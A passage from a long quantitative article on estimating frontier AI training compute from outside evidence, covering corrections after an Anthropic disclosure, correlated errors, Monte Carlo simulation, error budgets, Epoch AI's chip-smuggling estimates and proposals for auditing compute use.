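The earlier guess had r = 120 and N = 650 billion, which gives 3.0×10²⁶ FLOP. With a quarter of the compute and the same r, the model would have half as many parameters and be about half as expensive to run. To keep the estimated profit margin the same, Nesov would have had to lower the assumed serving utilization from 0.6–0.7 to about 0.3. Nesov compromised on r = 60, N = 450 billion and a serving utilization of 0.4. The running cost depends roughly on N divided by serving utilization, and that ratio is about the same in all three versions.

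The findings about the lower number format, serving utilization and tokens per parameter are therefore linked. Before the disclosure, an error in one of these inputs implied little about the others. Now that the total has a ceiling, a higher value for one means a lower value for another, just as with the metered power.

When the inputs are independent and log-normal, the standard way to divide such a correction among them is to give each input a share, in logarithms, equal to its squared log spread divided by the sum of the squared log spreads of all the inputs. Suppose the developer at the example site disclosed that its run had used a quarter of the estimated compute. The best estimate of the capacity share would fall from 0.3 to 0.15, and that of the duration from 90 to 68 days. Speed per megawatt would fall by a factor of 1.3, IT power from 300 to 270 MW, and utilization from 0.40 to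 0.38. Nesov's correction looks different partly because a guess about the number format is either right or off by a factor of two or more.

Nesov also lowered estimates for models that the disclosure may not cover.

| Model | Earlier estimate | Later estimate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 models | 3×10²⁶ FLOP | 7.5×10²⁵ FLOP | 4 times |
| Mythos 5 and the closely related Fable 5 | 1.3×10²⁷ FLOP | 3×10²⁶ FLOP, used as a hypothetical | 4.3 times |
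| Anthropic's next larger model, expected in 2027 | 6×10²⁷ FLOP | 1.5×10²⁷ FLOP | 4 times |

Nesov thinks Mythos 5 and Fable 5 probably took more than 10²⁶ FLOP, which would put them among the exceptions to Anthropic's "most". Lowering all three estimates by about the same factor makes sense if the original error was in the method, but it also makes the three new figures depend on the same guess about what went wrong.

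It is harder to judge how far the correction should extend to other developers. In an earlier post, Nesov suggested that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 might have used the same 1.3×10²⁷ FLOP as Mythos 5. That estimate should also fall if outsiders were wrong about the number format that the whole industry uses, but not if they underestimated how efficient Anthropic in particular had become. McCandlish's comments are consistent with the second explanation. According to IT之家, he said that Anthropic can't see other developers' figures but believes its own training is more efficient than theirs.

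When two estimates have equal log spreads and their errors have correlation ρ, learning that one was too high by a factor of f is a reason to divide the other by f^ρ. Suppose an estimate as uncertain as the example site's turned out to be four times too high. With a correlation of 0.25, the example site's median would fall by a factor of 1.4, from 6.7×10²⁶ to 4.7×10²⁶ FLOP. With a correlation of 0.5 it would fall to 3.4×10²⁶, and with perfect correlation to 1.7×10²⁶.

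Shared errors can also put the estimates for many models on the wrong side of a legal threshold at once. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ FLOP to define frontier models, according to 机器之心. Outsiders who overestimated the compute of most of the year's Claude models may therefore have assumed that the laws covered several models that were below the threshold.

backslashN considered the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, since smaller, unmonitored clusters might be enough to train dangerous models. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5 took 3×10²⁶ FLOP and the methods developed since then triple effective compute, a developer would still need 10²⁶ FLOP to match it. The capability of the released models was already public, so the lower compute figures imply a correspondingly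 higher efficiency. The disclosure therefore changes what outsiders should believe about the compute behind a given capability much more than what they should believe about the capability itself.

### Why experts make the same mistakes

Outside analysts work from a small amount of public evidence. Nesov concluded from the specifications of Nvidia's Rubin chips that developers will train in FP8, and others who read them may conclude the same. Epoch AI also assumes 8-bit training for most frontier runs, and its typical range for utilization is centered on Nesov's 40%. The example site uses 8-bit numbers, 40% utilization and 90 days. Agreement among these three estimates is therefore very weak evidence that the assumptions are right.

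Even figures that differ can come from one source. In the discussion under *Model size scaling in 2023–2031*, a reader asked whether Nesov's figure of 3–4 GW for a leading AI company at the end of 2026 came from an interview with Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis. The reader quoted a passage in which Patel expected Anthropic to reach 5 or 6 GW. Nesov answered that this included capacity cloud companies use to serve Anthropic's models, and that Patel had said "2+ GW" elsewhere in the interview, probably for the capacity Anthropic rents directly. Nesov then combined the lower figure with other clues to get about 3 GW. Someone who found 2, 3 and 5 GW in different forecasts might take them for three separate estimates of the same quantity, when they measure different things and all depend partly on what Patel said.

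News coverage makes one source look like several in the same way. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the 10²⁶ figure to Kaplan, IT之家 attributes it to McCandlish, and 机器之心 mentions both. All three reports rely on statements from a single company.

The formula for shared errors applies to experts as well as to sites. Ten equally good experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones, which limits the gain from pooling estimates. A second method that uses different evidence usually helps more than another expert with the same evidence. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 once from disclosed power and once from reported spending. The two estimates could easily have disagreed, so their agreement to within about 6% is stronger evidence than a second estimate from power would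 have been.

### What can be said when the correlation is unknown?

Observers seldom have enough past errors to measure a correlation, but they can still bound the combined error. The total log spread cannot exceed the sum of the separate log spreads, whatever the dependence. For the example site that limit is 1.93, the value for perfect correlation. If the errors are jointly normal in their logarithms and no correlation is negative, the 90% factor lies between 4.7 and 24. If no correlation exceeds 0.3, the factor is at most 8.8.

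When one step is much more uncertain than the rest, the total uncertainty also has a lower limit, because the smaller errors can't completely cancel the largest one. If one step has a 90% factor of 10 and three others have factors of 1.2, the total factor lies between 5.8 and 17, whatever the correlations. The example site has no such lower limit. Its widest step, the capacity share, has a log spread of 0.67, and the other four add up to 1.26, so in principle they could cancel it.

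All of these factors assume that the log errors are jointly normal, which is a stronger assumption than each one being normal on its own. A correlation describes how two errors are related on average, but errors that are nearly unrelated most of the time may still be large together in extreme cases. For example, the errors in an observer's estimates of power, chip type and duration may be almost independent at ordinary sites but all be large at a site the operator has disguised.

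A guarantee that holds under any dependence has to be weaker. Each of the five inputs has a 10% chance of being outside its 90% interval, so the chance that at least one is outside is at most the sum, 50%. Multiplying all five factors gives an interval of a factor of 24 either way, which is therefore guaranteed only to have at least a 50% chance of containing the true value. Raising that guarantee to 90% requires a 98% interval for each input, which widens the combined factor to about 90 if the inputs are log-normal.

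A better bound uses the shape of the distributions. Consider the 5% of cases in which the true training compute is furthest above the estimate. Over its own most extreme 5% of cases, a normal error averages 2.06 standard deviations, and over any other 5% it averages less. The total log error in the cases under consideration therefore averages at most 2.06 times the sum of the log spreads. The 95th percentile is the smallest total among these cases, so it can't be larger than their average. The same argument works for underestimates, which gives

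k_total ≤ exp(2.06 × (σ₁ + … + σₙ))

For the example site, the bound is a factor of about 54, which gives an interval from 1.2×10²⁵ to 3.6×10²⁸ FLOP. This is larger than the factor of 24 for perfect correlation, even though perfect correlation gives the largest possible standard deviation. Perfect correlation puts the most extreme values of all the inputs in the same few cases. A different arrangement could spread those values more evenly over the worst 5% of cases, so that the total is very high in all of them.

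An interval spanning more than three orders of magnitude is too wide for most purposes, and it covers combinations of errors that nobody has a reason to expect. Observers can usually do better by naming the common causes that worry them and recalculating the estimate for each. Epoch AI's model of chip smuggling includes a shared shock for a similar reason. At the example site, the median is 6.7×10²⁶ FLOP if the developer trains in FP8 and about 4.5×10²⁶ if it trains in BF16, allowing for the higher utilization that BF16 probably achieves. If the same doubt applies to 20 sites, the observer should switch all 20 to BF16 together and report both totals.

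## When is Monte Carlo simulation needed, and how is it done?

An observer needs Monte Carlo simulation when the log-normal formula describes some of an estimate's inputs badly. The example site has several such inputs: a capacity share that can't exceed 1, a choice between two number formats, and a small chance that the analysts have misidentified the cooling equipment. Simulation can handle all of them because it recomputes the estimate thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs, which requires no formula for the distribution of the result.

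### Where the log-normal formula goes wrong

The log-normal distribution for the example site's capacity share puts about 4% of its probability above 1. In a simulation, the observer can discard those draws and draw again, which is called truncation. Epoch AI did this in a 2023 model that forecast when AI might transform the economy, to keep growth rates above a minimum. For quantities that level off as they approach a ceiling, such as spending on training relative to the world economy, the same model used a smooth cap:

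capped value = limit × (1 − exp(−value ÷ limit))

This would be a poor choice for the capacity share, because it would also lower values well below the limit. A share of 0.9 would become 0.59, and the median would fall from 0.3 to 0.26.

A log-normal distribution fits the number format poorly because no format lies between FP8 and BF16, yet the distribution gives most of its probability to speeds that neither format has. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) also uses a continuous range, from the H100's 16-bit peak of 990 trillion FLOP/s to its 8-bit peak of 1,979 trillion. This matters little in an industry forecast where utilization ranges from 20% to 60%, since 16-bit training at 50% utilization is as fast as 8-bit training at 25%. For a single site, it is easy to give each format a probability and draw one in each round of the simulation.

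Totals over several sites are hard to calculate with a formula because a sum of log-normal quantities isn't log-normal, and percentiles don't add up the way means do. The sum of the 95th percentiles of 20 sites is usually far higher than the 95th percentile of their total. A simulation avoids this by adding up the sites' values within each round and taking percentiles of the resulting totals. If the observer's doubt about the number format applies to every site, the simulation draws one format per round for all 20 sites, but draws the error in IT power separately for each site.

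A Monte Carlo simulation can easily include a small chance of a large error. If there is a 2% chance that misidentified cooling equipment has made the power estimate three times too high, the simulation divides the power by three in about one round out of 50.

### The procedure

1. Choose a distribution for each input. It can be log-normal, truncated, or a short list of options with probabilities.
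2. Decide which inputs depend on each other. To give two normal errors a correlation of ρ, draw two independent standard normal numbers, a and b, and use a for one error and ρa + √(1 − ρ²)b for the other. It is often easier to draw the common cause first, for example by picking the company that uses the site and then picking chips, format and share from what is plausible for that company.
3. Draw one random value for every input.
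4. Put the values into the formula to get one figure for training compute.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, say 10,000 times, and sort the results. The 500th is the 5th percentile, the 5,000th is the median and the 9,500th is the 95th percentile.

For the example site, suppose there is an 80% chance that the chips are B200s and a 20% chance that they are H100s, a 70% chance of FP8 and a 30% chance of BF16, and a 2% chance of misidentified cooling equipment. The other inputs keep their earlier distributions, with the share truncated at 1, and all the errors are independent.

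In one round, the computer might randomly pick 370 MW of IT power and that the equipment was identified correctly, then B200 chips, BF16, a utilization of 0.37, a run of 70 days and a share of 0.59. Picking BF16 divides the result by 1.5, a factor that allows for BF16's higher utilization. This round gives 7.8×10²⁶ FLOP, and the next might give 2×10²⁶.

The following table shows the effect of adding the changes one at a time. Its figures come from numerical integration, which gives the values a simulation approaches as the number of rounds grows.

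| Version of the estimate | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Log-normal formula | 6.7×10²⁶ FLOP | 1.4×10²⁶ to 3.2×10²⁷ |
| Share can't exceed 1 | 6.4×10²⁶ FLOP | 1.4×10²⁶ to 2.8×10²⁷ |
| Chip and format as separate choices | 5.1×10²⁶ FLOP | 1.2×10²⁶ to 2.0×10²⁷ |
| 2% chance of a third of the power | 5.0×10²⁶ FLOP | 1.1×10²⁶ to 2.0×10²⁷ |

The simulation changes the interval's width only a little. The ends are on average a factor of 4.2 from the middle, compared with 4.7 from the formula. But the median falls by a quarter, almost entirely because every alternative on the list is slower than a B200 in FP8. An observer who thinks the site might have newer chips, or train in 4-bit numbers, should add those options, which would raise the median again. The formula is therefore good enough for the width of this estimate, and the simulation is useful mainly because the observer has to write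 down the alternatives.

### How many rounds are enough?

Because the draws are random, two simulations of the same model give slightly different answers. With 10,000 rounds, about 500 results fall below the true 5th percentile, with a standard deviation of 22, so the reported 5th percentile lies between about the true 4.6th and 5.4th percentiles 95% of the time. At the example site, that moves the lower end of the interval by about 4%. Halving this error takes four times as many rounds, which adds almost no time on a modern computer.

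Changing an input distribution matters much more. If the 90% factor for the capacity share were 5 instead of 3, the log-normal formula would put the lower end at 9.5×10²⁵ FLOP instead of 1.4×10²⁶, a third lower. Nobody has measured the share well enough to say which factor is right, and running more rounds can't fix that. More rounds only help with rare outcomes, since an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 10,000 rounds.

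Programming mistakes can also outweigh sampling error. In August 2023, Epoch AI fixed a bug that had produced extremely low compute requirements in a small percentage of its simulations. The model's published specification still contains what looks like a mistake. The text caps the gains from specialized hardware at 250, but the formula takes the larger of two numbers instead of the smaller, so as written it gives a gain of at least 250 from the first year. This mistake may exist only in the write-up, but readers can't find mistakes like it unless analysts publish their formulas.

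### Point estimates in a long product

Single best guesses can be badly misleading when a calculation multiplies many uncertain factors. The best-known case is the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations in our galaxy by multiplying seven factors, from the rate of star formation to how long a civilization lasts. People who use a single value for each factor often get a large number, yet astronomers haven't found anyone, a conflict known as the Fermi paradox.

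*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) uses a toy example to show how the paradox can arise from ignoring uncertainty. Nine factors multiply to give the probability that a star has a civilization, and each factor is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Setting every factor to its midpoint, 0.1, gives a probability of one in a billion per star. With 100 billion stars, the expected number of civilizations is then 100, and the chance of an empty galaxy is 3.7×10⁻⁴⁴. Drawing each factor at random from that range instead gives an empty galaxy 21.45% of the time.

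The average is 100 either way, but in the simulation a minority of draws with very high products accounts for much of it. The median draw gives about 9 expected civilizations, and roughly a quarter of the draws give fewer than one. The chance of an empty galaxy depends on how often the product is tiny, which the average doesn't show.

Sandberg and colleagues then gave the real factors ranges based on their reading of the science. The mean was 27 million civilizations and the median was 0.32, with a 52% chance that the expected number is below one. To rely less on their own judgment, they also picked each factor's value at random from other scientists' published estimates. That gave a mean of 53 million, a median of 100 and a 30% chance of a number below one.

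In the version with their own ranges, the result has two humps on a logarithmic scale, so it isn't close to log-normal. The cause is their distribution for the rate at which life begins, which has a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The equation uses the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins, which can't exceed 1, so about half the draws end up close to 1 and the rest are spread over dozens of orders of magnitude below it. Seven factors are too few to smooth out such an uneven distribution. The capacity share and the number format distort the result at the example site in a similar way, but only by a factor of two or so.

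The origin-of-life factor also largely determines the answer. Even with all the other factors at their most optimistic published values, the chance of a number below one is 41%. A modeler who gave the origin of life a much narrower range could bring the paradox back, and the simulation would run without error.

### Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips

Simulation is also useful for estimating computing capacity that satellite images can't show. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many AI chips smugglers brought into China through 2025 in violation of US export controls. A smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer, so researchers can estimate the same total from evidence about either step.

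The diversion route starts from indictments and investigative journalism. The alleged cases add up to about 280,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly 90% of that comes from two cases, one involving servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro and the other involving chips that appear to be missing from the data centers of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. The simulation includes the possibility that only half of the Supermicro servers, or none of the Megaspeed chips, reached China. It then reduces the total to account for inaccurate reporting and divides by the detection rate, the fraction of smuggling that has been discovered. Epoch AI gives this rate a median of 25% and a 90% interval of 10–80%, although a footnote gives 10–60%. The median draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

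The detection rate is the largest unknown. Using the middle of the range for both big cases and the median reporting accuracy of 80%, the estimate is about 150,000 H100-equivalents before adjusting for detection. Dividing that by a detection rate of 80% gives 190,000, and dividing by 10% gives 1.5 million. The full simulation has a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million, so uncertainty about the detection rate alone produces nearly the whole width of the interval.

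The resale route multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells. It follows an earlier estimate by Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. For 2024, the 90% interval for the number of vendors is 38 to 150, and the 95% interval for a vendor's yearly sales is 204 to 12,000 chips. Increasing the product to account for chips that bypass these vendors gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

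The width of that interval depends on how the simulation draws the vendors' sales. If it drew one average figure per round and applied it to every vendor, the uncertainty in sales would contribute a 90% factor of 5.5. If it drew an independent figure for each of 75 vendors, high and low sales would cancel out, and the factor would be 1.3. Epoch AI considered the first range unrealistically wide and the second too narrow, so its simulation applies a market-wide shock to all vendors and also varies each vendor's sales individually.

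The same problem arose when Epoch AI divided 2025 into three periods. It did so because the United States effectively banned sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules, from April to July, and some smugglers then operated on a much larger scale. With independent draws for each period, a high draw in one tended to offset a low draw in another. This made the 2025 total look more certain than the 2024 total, which came from a single annual draw. If each part of a year is as uncertain as the whole, splitting the year into three equal parts shrinks the relative spread by a factor of 1.7 without any new information. Epoch AI therefore multiplied all three periods by a shared yearly shock with a log spread of 0.5, which corresponds to a 90% factor of 2.3. It chose that size to make 2025 as uncertain as 2024, not from a measurement of how much the market varies.

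Epoch AI combined the two routes by averaging their draws, with more weight on diversion. The result is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Averaging narrows the interval because the two routes are seldom both extreme in the same direction in the same round. It also raises the median because both distributions have long upper tails. A draw of three times the median raises an average much more than a draw of a third of the median lowers it.

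If the two routes are roughly log-normal and their errors are independent, averaging them with equal weights gives 680,000, with an interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is so close to the published result that Epoch AI's simulation probably treats the errors as independent too. But the errors may be related, because several cases appear in both sets of evidence and journalists supplied much of the information for both. An analyst who thought one route might be wrong could pick one at random in each round instead of averaging them. With equal weights, that gives a median of about 610,000 and an interval from about 200,000 to 1.9 million.

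Comparing a simulation's output with what its makers believe can expose inconsistencies. Epoch AI says the true total is almost certainly above 300,000, but a log-normal curve fitted to the diversion route gives about a 20% chance that it is lower, and one fitted to the combined estimate gives about 6%. Either "almost certain" is too strong, or the simulation gives the allegations too little weight.

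Two other estimates are broadly similar, but they provide little independent support. CNAS estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% interval from 20,000 to 800,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk built on that figure to reach a cumulative 452,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's resale route also draws on CNAS. Epoch AI's total is higher partly because it assumes that more of the chips were recent models.

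### Do the intervals contain the truth?

Well-calibrated 90% intervals contain the true value nine times out of ten. Testing calibration requires many estimates with known answers. Forecasts of how many AI models will exceed a given amount of training compute come closest to meeting this requirement, because analysts can apply the method to earlier years and compare the results with what happened.

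Epoch AI's 2025 forecast simulates the compute of each year's largest training run, assigns the other models smaller amounts according to the historical pattern, and counts the models above a threshold. In the median scenario, the number of notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP rises from about 10 by 2026 to more than 200 by 2030. Epoch's analysts also checked whether the inputs were consistent with each other. An early version implied more electricity use in 2030 than they thought possible, so they cut the assumed cost of the largest computing cluster from about $300 billion to $200 billion.

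In a test, a simpler version of the method, fitted to data up to 2022, predicted the number of new models in 2024 with an average error of 5 models across four thresholds. With data only up to 2019, the average error was 8.5. These figures measure the typical size of the errors but not whether the intervals were wide enough.

A separate forecast from April 2025 did have its 90% intervals tested, and they contained every past value. This result is less impressive than it sounds. The table below gives the chance of a perfect record if the tests are independent.

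| How often the intervals really contain the truth | 5 tests | 10 tests | 20 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

Five successes are quite likely even if the intervals are too narrow. Twenty successes make it implausible that the intervals are too narrow and, to a lesser extent, that they are correct. The most likely explanation is then that they are too wide. Counts of models aren't independent tests, because every model above 10²⁶ FLOP is also above 10²⁵, and a cumulative count for one year includes all the models from the year before. The forecasters also knew the past when they designed the method, so they would probably have noticed and changed a version that failed.

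The values used as the truth are uncertain too. In a search for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI listed 33 and found another 22 that it thought were probably below the threshold but couldn't rule out. It inferred the compute of several listed models from their benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times too high.

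A shared error could go unnoticed in such a test. If analysts overestimate every model's training compute by a factor of two, both the trend they extrapolate and the later counts they compare it with will be too high, so the forecast can still pass. Analysts would need true figures from developers to detect the error, and Anthropic's disclosure isn't specific enough to correct the counts.

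## Which steps dominate the total spread, and what would narrow it?

The capacity share accounts for half of the uncertainty in the example site's training compute. IT power, which satellite images and permits help to measure, accounts for only 8%. The table below is the site's error budget, which lists each step's log spread and variance share. A step's variance share is its squared log spread divided by the total squared log spread. If the errors are independent, the shares add up to 100%, apart from rounding.

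| Step | 90% factor | σ | σ² | Variance share | Total 90% factor if the observer knew this step exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity share | 3 | 0.67 | 0.446 | 50% | 3.0 |
| Duration | 2 | 0.42 | 0.178 | 20% | 4.0 |
| Chip type and number format | 2 | 0.42 | 0.178 | 20% | 4.0 |
| IT power | 1.54 | 0.26 | 0.069 | 8% | 4.5 |
| Utilization | 1.3 | 0.16 | 0.025 | 3% | 4.6 |
| Training compute | 4.7 | 0.95 | 0.895 | 100% | |

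Observers already know IT power fairly well. Epoch AI writes that it can estimate the capacity of data centers "within surprisingly narrow margins". Knowing power exactly would lower the total factor only from 4.7 to 4.5, while knowing the capacity share would lower it to 3.0. Knowing the other four steps exactly but not the share would also leave a factor of 3, so learning the share would narrow the estimate as much as learning the other four together.

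### Why the widest step dominates

The capacity share's log spread is about 2.5 times that of IT power. Because the square-root rule squares each spread before adding them, the share contributes about 6.5 times as much as IT power to the total.

Cutting one step's log spread by a small percentage reduces the total log spread by that percentage times the step's share of the variance. A 10% cut in the log spread of the capacity share therefore lowers the total by about 5%, and the same cut for power lowers it by 0.8%.

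If an observer removes a step's uncertainty completely, the total factor falls from k to

k^√(1 − v)

where v is the step's variance share. The square root makes the gain smaller than the variance share suggests. Knowing the capacity share removes half of the squared log spread but only 29% of the log spread itself.

The ranking also changes as the observer learns more. Once the share is known, duration accounts for 40% of the remaining spread, and chip type and number format together account for another 40%. Learning the duration as well would reduce the factor to 2.4.

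### Adding algorithmic efficiency

Estimating effective compute adds two steps to the budget: seven months of progress at an uncertain rate, with a 90% factor of 1.5, and the developer's position relative to the field, with a 90% factor of 3. Together they have a factor of 3.2 and account for 36% of the squared log spread, and the total factor rises to 7.0. The developer's position and the capacity share then contribute the most, at 32% each. Knowing either one exactly would lower the total to 5.0, and knowing both would lower it to 3.2.

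These rankings depend on widths that are mostly assumed. The next table treats efficiency as a single step and shows results for two widths for efficiency and two for the capacity share.

| 90% factor for capacity share | 90% factor for efficiency | Total 90% factor | Variance share of capacity share | Variance share of efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Known exactly | 4.7 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 3 | 6.7 | 33% | 33% |
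| 3 | 10 | 16 | 16% | 69% |
| 10 | Known exactly | 13 | 81% | 0% |
| 10 | 3 | 16 | 69% | 16% |
| 10 | 10 | 31 | 45% | 45% |

The observer would face a factor of roughly 10 for efficiency if the reference model were three years old. The yearly gain has a 90% factor of 2, which compounds to 8 over three years, and combining that with the developer's factor of 3 gives about 10. A factor of 10 for the capacity share would mean the observer has almost no idea what the site is for. It also makes the log-normal distribution put about a fifth of its probability on shares above 1, which are impossible, so the totals of 13, 16 and 31 in the last three rows overstate how high the true value could be.

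Two rows have the same total of 16, but their steps rank in opposite order. The observer should look for a more recent reference model in one case and for evidence of how the company uses its chips in the other. The width of the final interval doesn't show which of these would help.

### Error budgets for real companies

Epoch AI's estimates of the computing capacity AI developers used at the end of 2025 include a 90% interval for each input, so their error budgets can be calculated the same way.

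| Estimate | Step with the largest variance share | 90% interval for that step | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's AI lab (chips that Meta owns) | The lab's share of Meta's capacity | 33–80% | 71% |
| Google DeepMind | Its share of Google's capacity | 32–67% | 63% |
| Anthropic | Total IT power | 0.99–1.89 GW | 81% |

For the two labs inside larger companies, the largest uncertainty is again who uses the chips. Epoch AI calls the split between Meta's lab and uses such as recommending posts and advertisements "the core source of uncertainty" in its Meta model. Anthropic rents its capacity, so the estimate for Anthropic doesn't require working out a share of a parent company's chips. But the power figure comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors about a competitor, so Epoch AI gave it a wide interval. Power can therefore dominate this estimate even when it is a minor step in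 others.

Analysts often test an estimate by changing one input and watching the result. Epoch AI did this with the fraction of Anthropic's power that goes to Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Raising it from 20% to 80% lowered the median by 15%, from 1.3 million to 1.11 million H100-equivalents. That range was wider than Epoch AI's own 90% interval of 35–70%. This kind of test is quick, but its result depends on the chosen range, whereas a variance share accounts for how likely each value is.

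### Variance shares without independence or a simple product

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', extend variance shares to models of any form. The basic index for an input is the fraction of the result's variance that would disappear, on average, if the observer learned that input. It can be estimated from a simulation:

1. Sort the rounds into groups with similar values of the input.
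2. Average the logarithm of the result within each group.
3. Divide the variance of those averages by the variance of all the results.

For a product of independent inputs measured in logarithms, this gives the ordinary variance shares. The simulated version of the example site has separate choices of chip and format and a 2% chance of misidentified cooling equipment. In that simulation, the capacity share still accounts for 50% of the spread, while chip and format together fall from 20% to 11% and power rises from 8% to 12%.

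The index depends on the scale, too. If the observer measures variance in FLOP instead of its logarithm, the capacity share's basic index in the original log-normal estimate is only 39%, and the five basic indices add up to 72%. The other 28% comes from interactions between inputs. For example, a high capacity share adds more FLOP when the run is also long. The total index, which also includes every interaction that involves the input, is 61% for the capacity share.

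Correlated errors cause the opposite problem. If duration and capacity share have a correlation of 0.5, the total factor for training compute is 6.0. Learning the share would remove 66% of the squared log spread, because it would also reveal something about the duration. Learning the duration would remove 48%. These figures overlap, so they can't be added together, but each still shows how much learning that input would narrow the estimate.

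### Evidence about the run itself

Narrowing the estimate of the capacity share requires information from inside the company, because satellite images don't show how it divides its chips. Anthropic has published a snapshot of its own compute allocation and plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures, with access similar to what its internal risk teams have.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a more detailed system. Each company would log all its computing work in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour), along with the type of chip, the time and the person responsible. It would then sort the work into categories, such as serving customers and research that makes models more capable, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check them.

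The published totals alone would help only a little. In one example, research on capabilities takes 64% of a company's compute, which would only set an upper limit on the average share of any one run. The auditor's log is much more useful because a run's chip-hours replace the separate figures for IT power, capacity share and duration.

Dean and Larsen think the basic version is too easy to cheat to be used for verifying a slowdown in AI development, but they argue that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6% even if a company tried to deceive the auditor. If this meant that 6% of the example site's compute could be mislabeled, a run that used 30% of the site might appear to use 24%, an error of a factor of 1.25. Combined with a factor of 1.3 for utilization and an assumed 1.5 for number format, the total factor for training compute would be about 1.7.

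Developers have sometimes published chip-time voluntarily. OpenAI reported that training ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. Epoch AI only had to assume 16-bit numbers and a utilization of 0.3 to estimate the training compute at 8.1×10²¹ FLOP. It didn't need to know where the chips were or what else they were doing.

A credible statement about the total can also narrow the estimate a great deal. If the observer learned only that the example site's run took less than 10²⁷ FLOP, the 90% interval would shrink to between 1.2×10²⁶ and 9.2×10²⁶ FLOP. Each end would be a factor of 2.8 from the middle, which is slightly narrower than the interval would be if the observer knew the capacity share exactly. But an observer who is checking the developer's honesty can't simply accept the developer's word.

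None of this reveals the developer's algorithmic efficiency. Even if training compute were known exactly, effective compute would still be uncertain by a factor of 3.2. Choosing a reference model from the same developer would help, because the reference would already include much of the developer's advantage. If this reduced the developer factor from 3 to 1.5, the total factor would fall from 7.0 to 5.3.

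Pretraining loss is another possible source, since Kaplan notes that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But models with the same loss have differed by 10 to 15 points on capability indexes, more than the 8.5 points of error from the example site's effective compute. Loss therefore can't replace the compute estimate unless the observer also knows what happened after pretraining.

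### Pooling two estimates

A second estimate of the same quantity can narrow the result without improving any single step. The usual method is to average the logarithms and give each estimate a weight of 1/σ², so that the more certain one counts for more. If the errors are independent, the log spread of the pooled estimate follows from

1/σ_pooled² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

Pooling two independent estimates that each have a 90% factor of 4.7 gives a factor of 3.0. A much less certain second estimate still helps. One with a factor of 10 would lower the 4.7 to 3.6, and one as uncertain as Epoch AI's Speculative class would lower it to 4.1.

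Correlation reduces the benefit. For two estimates with the same log spread σ and a correlation of ρ between their errors,

σ_pooled = σ × √((1 + ρ) ÷ 2)

If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, pooling the two estimates gives a factor of only about 3.9. Adding more estimates with the same correlation would never bring it below 3.0, the factor from pooling two independent estimates. A less certain estimate with correlated errors may add nothing. The estimate with a factor of 10 adds nothing when the correlation is 0.68, the ratio of the smaller log spread to the larger.

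How much a second independent estimate narrows the total spread depends on which step it covers. A second estimate of the example site's IT power, as good as the first, would lower the total factor from 4.7 to 4.6, while one of the capacity share would lower it to 3.9.

Two estimates of OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 can be pooled. The one based on disclosed power is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% factor of about 1.3 either way. The one based on cloud spending is 1.64 million, and Epoch AI gives it an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. If their errors are independent and roughly log-normal, the pooled estimate is 1.70 million, with a 90% factor of 1.25 either way. Epoch AI didn't pool them and used only the power estimate, because the spending method needs more assumptions.

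The power and spending estimates may not be fully independent. Epoch AI took OpenAI's 1.9 GW to be IT power partly because the alternative gave a surprisingly low number of chips. If Epoch AI expected more chips partly because of the spending figures, the spending estimate had already influenced the power estimate.

The pooling formula also does not account for whether the estimates agree. Two independent estimates, each uncertain by a factor of 4.7, should differ by more than a factor of 9 only one time in ten. A larger gap suggests that at least one stated interval is too narrow, and the observer should look for the mistake before averaging.

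For 2025, OpenAI's memo put Anthropic's power capacity at about 75% of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported spending on cloud computing was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests several explanations, including rapid growth late in the year, cheaper chips and differences in accounting. Each would require a different correction, and averaging the two percentages wouldn't correct for any of them.

### Six estimates for Stargate Abilene

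Stargate Abilene is a large data center in Texas that OpenAI uses. Epoch AI has six estimates of its total facility power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW. Some come from direct reports and others from Epoch AI's cooling and chip models. Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent value, which is well below the middle of the range.

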